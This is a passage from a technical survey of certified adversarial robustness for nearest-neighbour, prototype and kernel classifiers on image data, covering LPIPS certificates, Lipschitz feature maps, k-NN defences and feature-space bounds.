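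If the attack is measured in the learned distance itself, the triangle bound applies directly and no conversion is needed. Voráček and Hein did this for LPIPS, a distance that compares two images through the activations of a fixed neural network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. In the CIFAR-10 results quoted by Khan and colleagues, the prototype classifier labelled 80.3% of the unmodified images correctly and had certificates for 40.5%. An adversarially trained network labelled 71.6% correctly, but only 9.8% under attack.

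This certificate is only as good as LPIPS is at measuring visible change, and it implies little about robustness to pixel changes. LPIPS divides each activation vector by its length, so a tiny change in the pixels can produce a large LPIPS distance where the activations are close to zero.

Prototypes work well on MNIST without any feature map. According to figures that Khan and colleagues cite, Voráček and Hein's classifier was 97.3% accurate, and 96.2% of the test digits had certificates against pixel changes that add up to at most 1, compared with 95.0% for 1-NN. Photographs are harder, and Voráček and Hein found that prototypes based on pixel distances were not competitive on CIFAR-10.

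Khan and colleagues tried to make deep features usable by training the network to have a small L. They paired each training image with a noisy copy and penalised the network if the distance between their features was more than 0.032 times the distance between the images. They then froze the network and learned one prototype per class.

On MNIST, this model kept 52.9% accuracy against a gradient attack that could shift each pixel by 0.20, while every model without the penalty fell to almost zero. The penalty helped less on CIFAR-10. A second attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that succeeds, needed an average change of 0.194 with or without the penalty.

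Khan and colleagues do not present these results as certificates, because training did not enforce the limit. After training, 25% of the sampled MNIST pairs and 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs still violated it. Increasing the penalty tenfold reduced the CIFAR-10 violations to 40% but also lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%.

Even a network with no violations could have a much larger L, because random noise rarely points in the most sensitive direction. Suppose φ has a single feature, w·x, where w has length 1. Then L = 1, but a random step in 784 dimensions typically changes the feature by only about 0.036 (1/√784) times the step's length.

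The average for the MNIST network was 0.028. If this 16-feature network is roughly linear over the sampled distances, its largest stretch is between 0.2 and 0.8. That is 6 to 25 times the target of 0.032, so dividing s by the target would overstate the guaranteed radius by the same factor.

### Nearest neighbours on deep features as a defence

Several early proposals kept an ordinary network and replaced its last layer with a k-NN vote on the features. In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner reported that adding a vote among 75 neighbours to an adversarially trained network raised the average change needed to fool it on CIFAR-10 from 1.24 to 2.30. With features from an ordinary network, the vote lowered the average from 0.21 to 0.14. On MNIST, the best features without adversarial training reached an average of 3.07, slightly less than the 3.14 for k-NN on raw pixels.

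These averages are only upper bounds from heuristic attacks. The exact method for 1-NN cannot be used here because a plane in feature space usually corresponds to a curved surface in input space. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, retested such defences with a stronger attack adapted to them. The table gives the average Euclidean change on MNIST.

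| Model | Earlier attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN on raw pixels, k = 5 | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| k-NN on one layer of an ordinary network | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| k-NN on one layer of an adversarially trained network | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| k-NN on pooled features from several layers of an ordinary network | 2.01 | 1.26 |

The adversarially trained network without k-NN had an average of 2.83 under a standard attack on neural networks. k-NN on that network's features seemed slightly more robust than the network under the earlier attack, but was less robust under the stronger one. None of the k-NN defences did better than the network alone.

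The 2019 paper also included a certified version, which applies 1-NN to features from a network whose L is at most 1. The mean certificate fell from 0.96 on the raw MNIST pixels to 0.39 at the last feature layer, even though accuracy rose from 96.8% to 97.5%. The network can still shrink the gap between classes, because the limit on L only prevents it from stretching distances.

Khan and colleagues' 2026 experiments give some support to the original idea. On the same features from an ordinary network, prototypes were more robust than a linear last layer under all three attacks. But each attack used only one random start, and Khan and colleagues recommend stronger tests.

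### Kernel machines

A kernel machine scores a class by adding up contributions from all training points:

score(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The kernel K decreases with distance, and training sets the coefficients αᵢ, which can be negative. The kernel rules discussed earlier are simpler because each training point votes for its own label.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared kernel machines with neural networks on several image datasets. For each of 388 FashionMNIST images that all the models classified correctly, they used bisection to find the smallest perturbation size at which an attack succeeded. The median size was larger for a kernel machine trained with logistic loss than for adversarially trained networks. Because these sizes come from an attack, they are estimates rather than certificates.

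The differences in accuracy under attack were sometimes very large. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, the attacker could shift each pixel by 40/255. A Gaussian kernel machine with logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. The same kernel with squared loss kept only 12.5%, so the kernel alone doesn't explain the result. On untouched images, however, the logistic version was less accurate than almost all the other models.

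Yadav and colleagues ran a second attack that doesn't use the model's gradients, to check whether their gradient attacks were failing for technical reasons. They found no such problem for ordinary kernel machines, but the second attack reduced accuracy substantially further for a fast approximation to the Laplacian kernel. They also found that further rounds of learning could reduce the robustness of kernel machines that learn a matrix for measuring distance.

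The Lipschitz conversion does provide a certificate for the Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²). A kernel machine is a linear classifier on features whose inner products equal K. The squared distance between the features of x and x′ is 2 − 2K(x, x′), which is at most ‖x − x′‖²/σ², so L = 1/σ. Let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class, and let ‖g‖ be the length of its coefficient vector in feature space. The feature radius against that class is g(x)/‖g‖, so the certificate is

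σ g(x)/‖g‖,

taking the smallest value over the other classes.

For example, if one training point lies at 0 on a line and one of the other class lies at 3, with coefficients 1 and −1, the label switches at 1.5 for any bandwidth σ. The true radius at 0 is therefore 1.5, but the certified radius is 0.70 for σ = 1 and 0.07 for σ = 0.1. This gap may help explain why Yadav and colleagues think bounds derived in feature space are often too conservative.

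The feature map of the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), has no finite Lipschitz constant L. When the input moves by t, the features move by up to √(2t/σ), which exceeds any fixed multiple of t when t is small enough. A feature radius s still certifies an input radius of σs²/2.

### Which arguments survive a change of distance

The link between the r-interior and the robustness radius holds for any distance, as long as both use the same one. The triangle bound and the density bound (D − τ)/2 need only the triangle inequality. They therefore hold in feature space, with D the distance from φ(x) to the other class and τ the distance to the nearest same-class training point, both measured between features. In the input space, the guarantee becomes

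ρ(f, x) ≥ (D − τ)/(2L).

A good feature map can improve the bound (D − τ)/2 by bringing images of the same class closer together, which reduces τ. With raw photographs, τ may be so large that the bound is small or negative even when the classes are well separated.

Classes that are 2r apart in the input space may be much closer in feature space, or even overlap. If φ gives inputs from both classes the same features, labels that had no noise become noisy, and no amount of data restores the interior there. Preserving the separation requires a limit on how much φ can shrink the distance between differently labelled inputs, as well as the limit L on how much it can stretch distances.

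The guarantee for votes among many neighbours also carries over if φ(x) lies in the strict interior of feature space, with Lr as the allowance for the attack. It may need far fewer neighbours, because the number of possible votes depends on the number of features instead of the number of pixels. For 10,000 MNIST images, the number of neighbours falls from about 22,600 to about 500 with 16 features.

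That calculation assumes φ was fixed before the stored points were drawn. A network trained on the same points may have learned to place a mislabelled image among images of the class it was wrongly assigned, in which case the votes are no longer independent evidence about η. Storing separate labelled examples for the k-NN vote avoids this problem but leaves fewer for training the network.
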